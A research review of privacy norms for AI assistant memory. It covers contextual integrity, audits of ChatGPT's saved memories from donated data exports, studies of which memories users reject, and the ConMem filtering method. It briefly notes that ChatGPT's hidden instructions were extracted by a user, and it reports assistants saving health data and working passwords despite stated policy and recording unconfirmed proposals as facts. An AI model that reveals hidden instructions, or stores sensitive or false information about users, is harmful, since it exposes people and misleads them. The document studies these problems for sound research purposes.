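The argument depends on Ruth's question having a context with settled norms. That was easier to assume with older software. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, point out that developers used to build a system for one application, so they knew the context when they chose its privacy protections. A general-purpose assistant corrects grammar one minute and explains a prescription the next. No long tradition governs what people may tell it, and Nissenbaum herself accepts that for some new technologies it "may even be impossible to locate the relevant entrenched norms".

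She met an early version of this objection when people asked for a single set of privacy rules for the internet. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, she answered that people use the internet to bank, worship, study and shop, and bring the norms of those activities with them, so the internet isn't itself a context. Where an online activity has no exact predecessor, she looks for an older one with the same purpose. A web search resembles research in a library, and many public libraries promptly destroy their borrowing records. She concludes that search companies should keep search histories strictly confidential and perhaps delete them promptly too.

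By the same reasoning, using ChatGPT is no more a context than using the telephone. Ruth's first request resembles a question to a pharmacist and her second a visit to a careers adviser, and what each of them may do with a diagnosis is fairly clear. Nissenbaum also argued that companies should divide the information they hold by context instead of pooling it. For an assistant, that would mean keeping what it learns from health questions separate from what it learns from job applications.

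This reply works less well for other conversations. A user might write, "I've been depressed since the redundancy, can you help me tell my new manager?", which belongs to both health and work. Treating an assistant as a companion only partly resembles confiding in a friend, because a friend doesn't keep a searchable record for a company. In such cases Nissenbaum recommends starting from the purposes of the activity and working back to a norm. This gives people a way to argue about the case, but two careful people could still disagree, and the assistant has to decide within seconds whether to save what the user wrote.

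Ganesh and colleagues prefer to separate the uses. They give ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as examples of services that keep health conversations apart so that the company can apply stricter safeguards to them. The user then gives the conversation a definite context by choosing where to type. This doesn't help someone like Ruth if she asks about her sleep in the ordinary chat window.

### Norms, laws and preferences

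Developers who want an assistant to respect norms need a way to find out what the norms are. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including several benchmarks (standard sets of test cases), and concluded that all nine apply it too superficially.

Most of the nine filled in the parameters properly, and seven specified all five. But eight measured something other than appropriate flow, such as leaks of "sensitive" data, sharing more than a task needs, or breaches of a statute. All nine used a substitute for norms, usually legislation or the opinions of people recruited to rate examples. None included Nissenbaum's comparison of interests, values and purposes, so they could not recognise a new flow that breaks a norm for good reason.

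Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give examples of how the substitutes fail. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. A patient may hate the rule that doctors report certain diseases, but it serves public health. They also note that language models can change their answers when a tester rewords a question or reorders the options, and that none of the nine works controlled for either.

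This criticism limits what such tests can establish, but it doesn't refute the theory. An assistant that scores well may have learned the preferences of a few hundred survey respondents, or the contents of an American health law. That is still useful, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu allow, provided nobody calls it proof that the assistant respects privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. Testers need some kind of answer key, and preferences are reasonable evidence of norms. Nissenbaum cites her own surveys to show that people care about all five parameters.

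She therefore can't ignore surveys that come out differently. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each. In every scenario, someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose of the sharing and the subjects of the conversations. They also varied whether the participant had been asked for consent, merely informed or told nothing, and whether the conversations had been anonymised or had identifying details removed. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100.

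| Change to the scenario | Effect on the appropriateness rating |
|---|---|
| Told nothing, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 points |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 points |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 points |
| Merely informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Any other recipient, instead of a hospital | At most 1.3 points either way (not significant) |
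| Any other purpose, instead of improving users' experience of AI | At most 1.4 points either way (not significant) |

Tran and colleagues class consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details as transmission principles, so one of the five parameters clearly mattered. But participants hardly distinguished between recipients, which ranged from a hospital to an insurance company, and the subject of the conversations made no significant difference. These last two results fit poorly with the idea that people judge information flows by all five parameters.

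The best reply is that the study's averages could hide the effects that contextual integrity predicts. Under that theory, whether a recipient is appropriate depends on the type of information and the purpose. A hospital is a good recipient for a conversation about symptoms but a strange one for a conversation about a legal dispute. Tran and colleagues mixed recipients, subjects and purposes at random and estimated the average effect of each, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. They acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false positives.

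Participants also disapproved of nearly every scenario. Even for a hospital that had asked for consent and received anonymised conversations, the model's estimated rating was about 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50. People who already object to any outside sharing may not care much who the recipient is. No scenario involved an assistant reusing its own memory, where the information need not leave the company and what matters is which task it is used for. The study is good evidence that the recipient has no large average effect when a company passes chats to others, but we can't infer from it whether Ruth would mind about the letter.

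Participants rated being informed almost as highly as being asked for consent. If this is also true of saved memories, a visible notice might satisfy people nearly as well as a request for permission, though it would take another study to find out.

### Facts that were harmless apart

Ruth stated her diagnosis outright. An assistant could also have inferred it from facts she shared on separate occasions, such as a pill she wanted reminders for, a run of bad nights and a standing Thursday appointment. Background synthesis combines facts in this way. If each fact was appropriate to share, it is hard to say which flow violated contextual integrity.

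Nissenbaum retells an old story about how combining pieces of information can reveal more than each does alone. A priest remarks at a party that the first person who confessed to him was a murderer. Later a guest greets the priest and mentions having been his first penitent. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest is a murderer. In a more recent case, the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases.

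She answers that the norms for a set of facts don't carry over to a conclusion drawn from them. Target's customers may have accepted that the shop knew what they had bought, but a pregnancy inferred from those purchases is a different type of information with its own norms. She compares such a conclusion to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend on the grounds that each ingredient is harmless. If an assistant concludes from Ruth's reminders and appointments that she has depression, it should handle that conclusion as a diagnosis.

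KC and colleagues describe a harder case, which they call compositional harm, where every step is lawful and necessary to the result, but the whole chain breaks the norms of the setting where the information began. In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. The survivor confides in a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return. Later the chatbot helps them with an insurance form, and its draft doesn't mention cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk. The chatbot company and the insurer have exchanged nothing, and a reviewer who checked either company alone would find no breach of the law.

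This is a more serious problem for the law than for contextual integrity, because every step may be lawful even though some are inappropriate. When the chatbot puts something a user said while seeking comfort into an insurance form, it repeats the mistake it made with Ruth's letter, and filling in the five parameters for that step would reveal the mistake. KC and colleagues acknowledge that purpose limitation would also catch the step if the law tied purposes to the context in which people shared the information.

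Inference weakens rules that depend only on the type of information. If an assistant can guess a diagnosis from a user's sleep and appointments, a rule against saving diagnoses won't achieve much. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reject the extreme claim that AI can infer everything from everything. They argue that developers often force complex traits to fit data that represent them poorly, so many impressive inferences deserve less trust than they get. But they agree that the type of information isn't enough on its own, which is a reason to use the other parameters too.

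One such rule for memory would be to use what a person says in a health conversation only for later health questions. The assistant could follow it without recognising every fact that might hint at an illness, but it would need to know which conversation each fact came from. Nissenbaum and several colleagues have been developing a similar idea, which they call "origin", for cases where the type of information no longer gives enough protection. A list of saved memories can record an origin for each entry, but a single sentence in a synthesised profile may combine information from health conversations and other conversations.

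## Who decides what gets saved

Ruth and her saved diagnosis are invented, but ChatGPT has written many similar entries about real people. Researchers can study these entries because some users have donated copies of their accounts. In three analyses of these copies, researchers could trace fewer than one in twenty entries to a request from the user.

### How a data export reveals a write

ChatGPT writes saved memories with a tool called "bio". When OpenAI began testing the feature, Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions, which described the tool. To save something, the model sends a message to "bio", and in future conversations the text of that message appears in a part of the prompt called the "model set context".

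A user can ask OpenAI for an export that includes their whole chat history. It contains messages from the user, the model and the tools, and each message points to the one before it. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, researchers searched for messages from the bio tool that read "model set context updated". They followed the pointers back to the model's message to the tool, which contains the text of the memory, and then to the user's message just before that. This let them compare what ChatGPT saved with what the user had typed.

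An export of this kind is a history of writes, so it can differ from the list in the user's settings. The bio tool also handles updates and deletions, and deleting a saved memory doesn't remove the chat that produced it.

### Two groups of donors

The 80 participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* lived mainly in the United States and Europe. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. The researchers found 2,050 memory writes in the accounts of 65 of them. Even in the conversations with writes, ChatGPT saved something after only about one in eleven of the 22,971 user messages.

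Zaman and Hoque used a larger collection, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) describe in detail in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Its 1,252 donors came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and the researchers recruited them through Clickworker, which pays people for small online tasks. Zaman and Hoque left out people who had sent ten messages or fewer. Of the 1,057 who remained, 766 had saved memories.

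In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella also analysed memories from 766 users out of more than 1,200 donors and cites the same collection, so these are almost certainly the same people Zaman and Hoque studied. He counted 12,112 memories and they counted 7,051, probably because they combined all the entries from one conversation into a single record. The three analyses therefore cover two groups of users, and Garimella's results aren't an independent check on Zaman and Hoque's.

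| Analysis | Users with memories | Entries | Entries with no detected request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* | 65 | 2,050 | 96% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 (joined by conversation) | 95.36% |
| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 | 99.4% |

Neither group is a random sample of ChatGPT users, because everyone in both was willing to hand over years of conversations for research. People with the most sensitive chats may have been the least willing to share them. If so, the analyses understate how much sensitive information ChatGPT saves.

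### How many requests the searches missed

To detect requests, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* searched the message before each write for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". It found 84 requests among the 2,050 entries. Zaman and Hoque searched for similar phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to allow for typing errors.

A keyword search misses implied requests. "From now on, call me Sam" contains none of the listed terms, though Sam clearly wants ChatGPT to remember the name. The search also misses an instruction the user gave several messages earlier. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* lists only English terms, although 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages.

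Other errors count messages as requests when they aren't. "What should I buy at the store?" would count if ChatGPT saved something after it, and so would a pasted email in which a colleague writes "remember to book the room". Words like "store" and "remember" can also make an assistant save something when the user never intended it to. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) pasted text containing such cues into test accounts, and the amount of personal information stored rose by 25% in Microsoft's Copilot and 15% in Claude.

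The main finding would hold even if the keyword search had missed most requests. If it had caught only one in four, users would have requested about 16% of the entries, and ChatGPT would still have written 84% unprompted. Requests would account for half of the entries only if the search had missed about eleven of every twelve. But 95.36% is more precise than the evidence supports. Garimella found signs of a request in only 0.6% of memories from what seem to be the same donors, about an eighth of Zaman and Hoque's share, and he doesn't explain how he identified the requests.

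These are also shares of entries, and the share of people who ever make a request is much higher. Of the 65 people with memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 25 had asked ChatGPT to save or change something at least once. OpenAI's statement that saved memories relied on "strong cues" is hard to reconcile with these results unless a strong cue can be much weaker than an instruction.

### What the entries contain

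About 65% of the memories Garimella examined held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project such as learning Mandarin or building an app, or a fact about how the user works. His own list was more personal and included his partner's name, his child's age, the city he lives in and medicines he takes.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 28% of entries contained personal data as the General Data Protection Regulation defines it, such as a name or details of economic or social identity. 7% of entries contained data in the "special categories" that the regulation gives extra protection, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Because most people had many entries, 54% of participants had at least one in a special category, and 35% had at least one about health.

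A language model, GPT-4o, assigned these labels, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| What the model labelled | Agreement between two people | Agreement between people and model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and special-category data | 88% | 74% |
| Psychological content | 96% | 93% |
| Whether the chat supports the entry | 99% | 93.7% |

The 74% agreement rate is poor. If 28% and 7% are the true shares, a labeller who always answered "no" to both questions would be right about 82% of the time on average. The 28% and 7% are therefore rough estimates, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

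The labels for psychological content are more reliable, but the category is broad. The researchers found such content in 52% of entries, counting any reference to what a person feels, believes, knows, intends or wants. "User prefers work-life balance" would qualify, and so presumably would a preference for short answers. Desires and preferences appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14%, or about 7% of all entries. Some of these are very revealing, such as one recording that a user feared failure, especially over major career decisions.

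ChatGPT also saves facts about people who don't use the account. Garimella found identifying details about someone else in 703 memories belonging to 205 users. The details included children's names, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. In Nissenbaum's terms, the subject of the information is someone who took no part in the conversation. An ex-partner can't review or delete the entry, and probably doesn't know it exists.

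### How closely entries follow what users said

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* measured what share of the words in each memory also appeared in the user's history. The average was 84%, but the paper describes this as the share of memories directly grounded in what the user said. Common words match easily in a long history, and the history included memories ChatGPT had written earlier, so a mistake in one memory could make a later one look well supported. The average overlap with only the message that triggered each memory was 47%.

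An entry with low overlap can still be right, since a good summary often uses new words. In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether the user's history supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as reasonable inferences. The other 9% had weak support or none, close to the 11% that Ghimire and colleagues rated low in accuracy.

Some of the entries rated as unsupported may have been correct, because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others went beyond the evidence. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The guess is reasonable, but the user could have been looking for music for a friend's party.

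### How many entries are about health

Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of entries contain health disclosures, but most of these reveal nothing about anyone's health. Of these 2,899 entries, 1,805 give someone's age, gender or occupation as background to a medical question. Another 496 concern habits such as diet, exercise and sleep. The remaining 598, about 8.5% of all entries, cover symptoms, stigmatised conditions, hospitals and doctors, living conditions, and identifiers such as medical record numbers.

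The study used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 to assign each entry a category and a risk score from 1 to 5. The model was instructed to match the score to the category, so an entry in the age, gender or occupation category, for instance, should have scored 2. A comparison of the study's totals shows that the model often didn't follow this rule.

| Risk score | Entries expected from the categories | Entries given this score |
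|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 4,152 | 5,760 |
| 2 (low) | 2,301 | 911 |
| 3 (moderate) | 208 | 124 |
| 4 (high) | 187 | 160 |
| 5 (extreme) | 203 | 96 |

At least 1,608 of the 2,899 "health disclosures" received the score reserved for entries with no personal health data. A likely reason is that Zaman and Hoque first wrote the instructions for whole conversations, where the model could check whether someone gave their age while asking about an illness. An entry such as "User is a 34-year-old teacher" doesn't include the question that prompted it.

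Two people checked the model's answers on 200 cases and found 94% of them right. Agreement is easier when reviewing a model's answers than when labelling cases from scratch, and the reviewers evidently missed the mismatch between categories and scores.

The 8.5% estimate is more useful than the 41%. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found health information in 61% of the special-category entries, or about 4% of all entries. The two studies used different criteria, but together they suggest that between about 4% and 8.5% of entries concern the user's health in a meaningful sense.

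### OpenAI's policy on sensitive information

When it announced memory in 2024, OpenAI said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Fortune (2024) reported that the company also designed the feature to refuse to save passwords and passport numbers. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page about a summary of each user's 2025, also said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless asked. OpenAI's memory FAQ had similar wording in January 2026.

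ChatGPT saved sensitive information without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports special-category data in 7% of 2,050 entries, or about 144. Even if all 84 of the save requests the researchers detected had been for such data, about 60 of those entries would have had no request. The same calculation for Zaman and Hoque leaves at least 270 of the 598 more specific health entries without a request. Both results depend on imperfect labels and keyword searches, and neither paper directly counts how many sensitive entries users had requested.

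Garimella found 23 memories that contained medical records, and every one he checked was highly specific. One listed six drugs by name, most with the exact dose. Another memory contained a student's working database username and password, and a third contained a working token that would give anyone access to an account's analytics. The rule against saving passwords had failed in at least the student's case.

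A company that says it steers or trains a model away from something hasn't promised that it will never happen, so the fairer question is how much the training helped. Zaman and Hoque's data allow a rough answer, because they labelled conversations and memories in the same way:

| Content | Share of conversations | Share of memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and physical state | 3.4% | 1.8% |
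| Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or HIV | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| High or extreme privacy risk | 3.62% | 3.63% |

Stigmatised conditions were about as common in memory as in the chats, but they should have been much rarer in memory if the training had worked well. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT saves memories mainly from conversations in which people talk about themselves, and those contain more health information. Still, it gives no sign of a strong filter, and it doesn't support Zaman and Hoque's own claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses.

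The autumn 2026 version of OpenAI's memory page no longer says that ChatGPT is trained to avoid saving sensitive information. OpenAI now warns that such information "can appear in Memory if you share it", and advises people to review their settings or use a temporary chat without personalisation. The new wording reflects the audits' findings more accurately, but it leaves users to prevent the problem themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes a tool, Attribution Shield, that would warn people before they send a message likely to produce a sensitive memory.

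### How a passing symptom becomes a lasting trait

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT in March that he has been coughing since Tuesday and asks whether he should see a doctor. ChatGPT could then save an entry like this example from Zaman and Hoque: "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The entry omits when the cough began and the fact that the man was asking a question. Its present tense, which suits facts such as "User lives in Leeds", makes a week's illness read like a permanent condition.

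The entry then stays until someone changes or deletes it. OpenAI's FAQ said in January that ChatGPT always considers saved memories in future responses. If the man asks for a hiking route in October, ChatGPT may plan a gentle one, as if he had a weak chest.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns temporary symptoms into "permanent diagnostic traits". This claim combines two changes. The first makes a temporary symptom look permanent, as with the cough. The second turns a symptom into a diagnosis, for example by saving "User has asthma". Their published examples of saved symptoms show only the first change, and a language model replaced the personal details in all their examples to protect the donors. The paper doesn't count how often either change happened, although each entry in their data came with the message that prompted it.

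The first change probably happens often, because a short summary with no date is enough to cause it. "User likes Nirvana" is the same mistake with lower stakes, since one request became a lasting taste. The second may be rarer. In one memory Garimella describes, ChatGPT recorded that a user believed they might have antisocial personality disorder. It kept the user's doubt rather than recording a diagnosis, although a sentence like that is sensitive either way.

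ChatGPT's instructions may even encourage the first change. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* cites a leaked copy of the GPT-5 instructions, which told the model to save useful, lasting information and avoid short-lived facts. Ideally, the model would not save the cough at all, but when it does, phrasing the cough as a lasting fact makes the entry appear to follow the rule.

Background synthesis could in principle change "User has a cough" to "User had a cough in March 2026", as it does for a finished trip to Singapore. But OpenAI's published examples involve travel and a birthday party, which have clear end dates, whereas there is no date after which the software can treat an illness as over.

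### Whether unrequested means unwanted

Users can expect an assistant to save details they didn't ask it to save. Someone who has read that ChatGPT saves useful details, or has seen the "Memory updated" notice a few times, may predict most entries correctly. Zaman and Hoque found in their tests that the notice didn't appear every time, so some users will have had less warning than OpenAI says they get.

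Users may welcome memories they didn't ask ChatGPT to save. If about 65% of memories are mundane and users requested no more than about 5%, then at least 60% are both mundane and unrequested. Many people would be glad not to have to ask for each of these. A feature that saved only on command would also lose facts that users don't think to save until they need them.

Even health memories can be welcome. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the woman had once uploaded, and the nurse agreed. This fits the narrower norm for Ruth's diagnosis, since ChatGPT used medical facts to answer a medical question.

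Some users leave memory on to avoid having to make requests, so the lack of a request does not always mean a lack of consent, although Zaman and Hoque treat it that way. But OpenAI had told users that it trained ChatGPT not to save details such as a diagnosis unless they asked. Saving something without a request can therefore be acceptable for a coding preference but violate a reasonable expectation for medical information.

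The 96% figure shows that ChatGPT usually makes the first decision about what to keep, leaving users to correct it afterwards if they notice. It doesn't show which entries users object to, because none of the three audits asked donors what they thought of their entries.

### What exports reveal since June 2026

All the donated conversations date from before June 2026, so they show separate saved memories rather than the synthesised profile that ChatGPT builds now. Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, exports no longer contain memory entries. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* lists "chat history and other relevant account data" among the contents but does not mention saved memories or the memory summary.

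Even an export that included the summary would be less informative than the old logs. OpenAI says the summary may omit details ChatGPT can use. One line can also draw on many conversations, so there may be no single message to check for a request to save it. Researchers could still compare the summary with the chats, but they couldn't repeat the 96% calculation.

Researchers can instead create accounts and test them from the outside. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues invented two users with unusual personal details, had them chat with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the companion app Replika, and then asked each assistant about those details. The assistants were unlikely to guess them, so a correct answer was strong evidence that the assistant had kept them. The assistants stored facts about family, health and other subjects even when the chats contained no cue such as "remember".

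On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20% less than the researchers could get the assistants to reveal. OpenAI was still rolling out its new system during those months, so the ChatGPT results may partly describe the old one. The method also can't show what ChatGPT has concluded about real people from years of conversation, which the donated exports would have revealed.

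## Which saved memories people reject

For *Characterizing Memory Misalignment in Human-LLM Interaction From User Perspectives* (2026), Jingruo Chen and colleagues had users judge individual memories and decide whether an assistant should store each one. The audits lack these judgments. Memory misalignment is a mismatch between what an assistant stores or reuses and what its user considers accurate and appropriate.

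*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses these data. Each record contains a candidate memory, the user's rating of its accuracy, the decision whether to store it, and a short comment. Of 1,079 memories, users would store 779 (72.2%) and reject 300 (27.8%). If the same share held for the accounts in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which averaged about 32 entries, the average user would want about nine entries removed.

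That is only a rough guide. The memories concern chatbots for Chinese users, and *ConMem* doesn't report how many people judged them or how the researchers found those people. If a few people judged hundreds of memories each, the result could mostly reflect their tastes.

### Nine reasons for rejection

Each record also has one reason type. The paper names some of these types without explaining them, and the sample entries in the table are illustrations.

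| Reason | What is wrong with the entry | Sample entry | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | It contradicts what the user said or knows | "User accepted the job in Leeds", when they turned it down | 108 |
| Over-inference | It goes beyond the evidence | "User is a marathon runner", after one question about training | 55 |
| Wrong level of detail | It is too broad or too narrow to be useful | "User bought two tins of white paint" | 33 |
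| Misapplied context | It carries a fact from one setting into others | "User prefers formal language", from a letter to a court | 31 |
| Incomplete memory | It leaves out something important | "User avoids dairy", without the exception for hard cheese | 18 |
| Staleness | It used to be true | "User is looking for a flat", after they moved in | 17 |
| Wrong attribution | It belongs to somebody else | "User is vegetarian", when a colleague is | 15 |
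| Mistaken identity | It gets wrong who the user is | "User's name is Priya", from the signature on a pasted email | 11 |
| Privacy overuse | It may be true, but the user doesn't want it kept or used | "User is getting divorced" | 11 |

The cases add up to 299 because one rejected memory has the label "directly relevant", which otherwise goes to the wanted ones.

An entry can be false because the assistant treats its own suggestion as the user's decision. Suppose it proposes moving a weekly call to Tuesday, and the user changes the subject. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memory of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after exchanges like this. Of the unanswered proposals they saved, the agents recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed facts.

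Over-inference is harder to define, because every useful summary goes a little beyond the user's words. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), who built a test of it called MirageBench, use the term for models that fabricate attributes the evidence doesn't support. It can start with a single remark. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models on writing memory notes after an ordinary chat, such as one about a dinner menu, in which the user also mentioned in passing being anxious about numbers or forms. Between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned the subject of the remark, compared with at most 5% after the same chat without it. These figures count any mention, so some notes may have reported the remark without inferring anything from it.

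The effect on later answers was smaller. With the notes in memory, the models more often left out information the user needed for a decision. But an earlier chat without the remark could have a similar effect, and the remark made a clear difference for only one of the five models, DeepSeek.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes some real cases of the other types. The researchers built software that draws conclusions about people from their exported ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users in the United States to rate 215 conclusions about themselves. One participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the software took a detail in it to be true of them. It gave another participant the wrong name. A third had brainstormed about acting for a business class, and the software listed "acting" as an interest,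 which is roughly what misapplied context means.

When people share an assistant, it can also attribute one person's facts to another. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put ten long conversations between different people into one memory store and asked questions about the speakers. When a speaker shared a name with someone in another conversation, 54% of the prompts included a fact from the wrong conversation. Filtering by participant cut this to 30%.

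Stale entries often concern temporary states. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, includes the example of a cold from weeks earlier. One participant would have preferred the companion not to keep a temporary mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough".

### Wrong more often than private

About two-thirds of the rejected memories (206) were false, unsupported, out of date or about the wrong person. Another 51 had the wrong level of detail or left something out. Only 42 (14%) were classed as misapplied context or privacy overuse, meaning that an accurate fact was used where it didn't belong.

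This limits what contextual integrity can explain, because a false entry is objectionable even when every flow is appropriate. If Ruth's assistant had saved the wrong antidepressant and used that entry only to answer her health questions, it would have respected the context and still put her at risk. The obvious complaint about the vegetarian colleague entry is that it is untrue, though one could also treat it as a flow with the wrong subject. Explaining most of the entries people reject requires an account of accuracy as well as privacy.

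The 206 wrong entries are 19% of all the memories, about twice the 9% that *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found to have weak or no support. The two samples differ, but it makes sense that users would find more errors than a language model, which can check an entry only against the chat history. Users can also check it against what they know about their own lives.

Several of the nine types describe how an assistant uses a memory, but the users decided only whether to store it. To see misapplied context in "User prefers formal language", a user has to imagine a later conversation in which that memory does harm. The counts for these types therefore depend on how far ahead each user thought.

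Users may also approve an entry without knowing its effects. In an experiment for *Biased or Personalized?*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated 800 websites from requests that differed only in the person's name and age. The online shops they built for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript than those for men. A name and an age look harmless in a memory list, and the study's interviewees mostly thought personalisation affected a site's content, not its code.

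### Why privacy is prominent in interviews

Privacy overuse accounts for 11 of the 1,079 memories, about 1%. Yet people talk about privacy at length when researchers interview them about memory.

Studies record objections to saved memories partly because interviewers ask about them. Zhang and colleagues set out to study privacy perceptions, and their 18 participants described four different ideas of how memory works. Xu and colleagues recruited only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something. They sorted these incidents into 15 categories, including stigmatised activities and moments of emotional vulnerability. They chose not to report how common each category was, because their recruitment method made such figures meaningless.

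The share of people who object to at least one saved memory can also be much larger than the share of memories they object to. If 1% of entries are too private and they are spread randomly across users, someone with 32 entries has about a 28% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28), and one is enough to give them a bad experience to describe in an interview. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, the average comfort rating was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

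Some privacy complaints are probably missing from the data because each rejected memory is labeled with only one reason. A user without depression who finds the entry "User has depression" may dislike it both because it is wrong and because it concerns their health. Complaints about misapplied context also overlap with privacy complaints. People may also have withheld their most private memories from the researchers, or never told the assistant such private facts at all.

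Monteiro and colleagues asked participants directly about comfort and got a higher figure, with 15 of the 215 conclusions (7%) rated accurate but uncomfortable. One concerned legal records that touched on gender identity, which the participant called sensitive "in the current political climate". Another participant didn't want anyone to learn of unpublished research. But the software had picked half of the conclusions for their sensitivity, so the rate for ordinary memories is probably lower than 7%, though still higher than 1%.

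Even in that study, participants were uncomfortable more often with conclusions about them that they considered inaccurate (22 of roughly 34) than with those they considered accurate (15 of 166). One participant, whose single request the software had recorded as a habit, said, "I only asked you one time." Participants also saw little use in 23 of the accurate conclusions. One wondered "why it would want to know that" about a correct description of how she planned things.

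The ratings also help separate the two kinds of expectation, because a surprising conclusion breaks a predictive expectation and an intrusive conclusion breaks a normative one.

| Participants' rating of the conclusion | Number | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

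Surprise and intrusiveness each lowered comfort in a statistical model that included both. A company could therefore make some intrusive memories more tolerable by warning people about them. However, a score of 3.17 is still well below 4.82 and is based on only 12 conclusions.

### The colleague who doesn't eat meat

*ConMem* opens with a user who asks for a fine-dining restaurant for a farewell dinner and mentions that a co-worker doesn't eat meat. The assistant saves "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday. The assistant removes every beef dish from its suggestions and warns the user about their diet.

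A filter could stop this by rejecting the memory when the assistant proposes it. ConMem, the method the paper is named after, tries to do this by having a language model read the conversation and the candidate memory, then write three requests the user might make later. The memory should help with the first and make no difference to the second. The third includes a change, such as a different person or an explicit exception, that would show if the memory is being applied too broadly. A second model call checks that the requests fit these roles and don't reveal the memory's content.

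The model then answers each request twice, once with the memory and once without it, under otherwise identical settings. Neither run includes the original conversation, so any difference should come from the memory or from chance.

Two further checks compare each pair of answers. A judge reads the original conversation and picks the better answer without knowing which one used the memory. An auditor, who does see the memory, decides whether it changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. ConMem converts the results into points:

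- For the relevant request, a useful change that the judge also prefers earns 1 point, and a risky one loses 1.
- For the irrelevant request, an unnecessary change loses half a point, and a risky one loses 1.
- For the risky request, a useful change that the judge prefers earns half a point, an unnecessary one loses half a point, and a risky one loses 1.5.

Anything else scores zero. The average of the three scores is the memory's "counterfactual memory treatment effect". ConMem stores the memory if the average is positive and rejects it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, another judge reads the conversation, the memory and the answers, and decides whether to store it.

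The paper doesn't publish scores for the vegetarian example. The requests, answers and scores in this table are made up to show how the method would work.

| Imagined request | Without the memory | With the memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant: "Plan five dinners for me." | A varied menu | A menu without meat | −1.0 |
| Irrelevant: "Shorten this email to my landlord." | A shorter email | A shorter email | 0 |
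| Risky: "Find a steakhouse for my birthday." | Three steakhouses | Vegetarian restaurants and a warning | −1.5 |

The average is (−1.0 + 0 − 1.5) / 3 ≈ −0.83, so ConMem rejects the memory.

The same memory could pass if the requests were slightly different. Suppose the relevant request is "Where can I meet my old colleague for lunch?" The false memory leads the model to suggest a restaurant with good vegetarian food, which suits the colleague, so the judge prefers that answer and the auditor calls the change useful. Suppose also that when the user explicitly asks for a steakhouse, the model follows the request and ignores the memory. The scores are 1, 0 and 0, the average is about 0.33, and ConMem stores the false memory because it happened to help with one request.

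In practice, ConMem seems to fail in much this way. Zhang, Ji and colleagues report that when it wrongly stored a memory, the relevant request had usually scored well (0.85 on average) and the risky request had exposed almost nothing. ConMem rejected five of the 15 memories about the wrong person, the kind the paper opens with.

### How well ConMem filters

ConMem's decisions matched the users' in 75.16% of the 1,079 cases. An assistant that stored everything would have matched them in 72.2%, the share of memories users wanted, so ConMem got only 32 more cases right.

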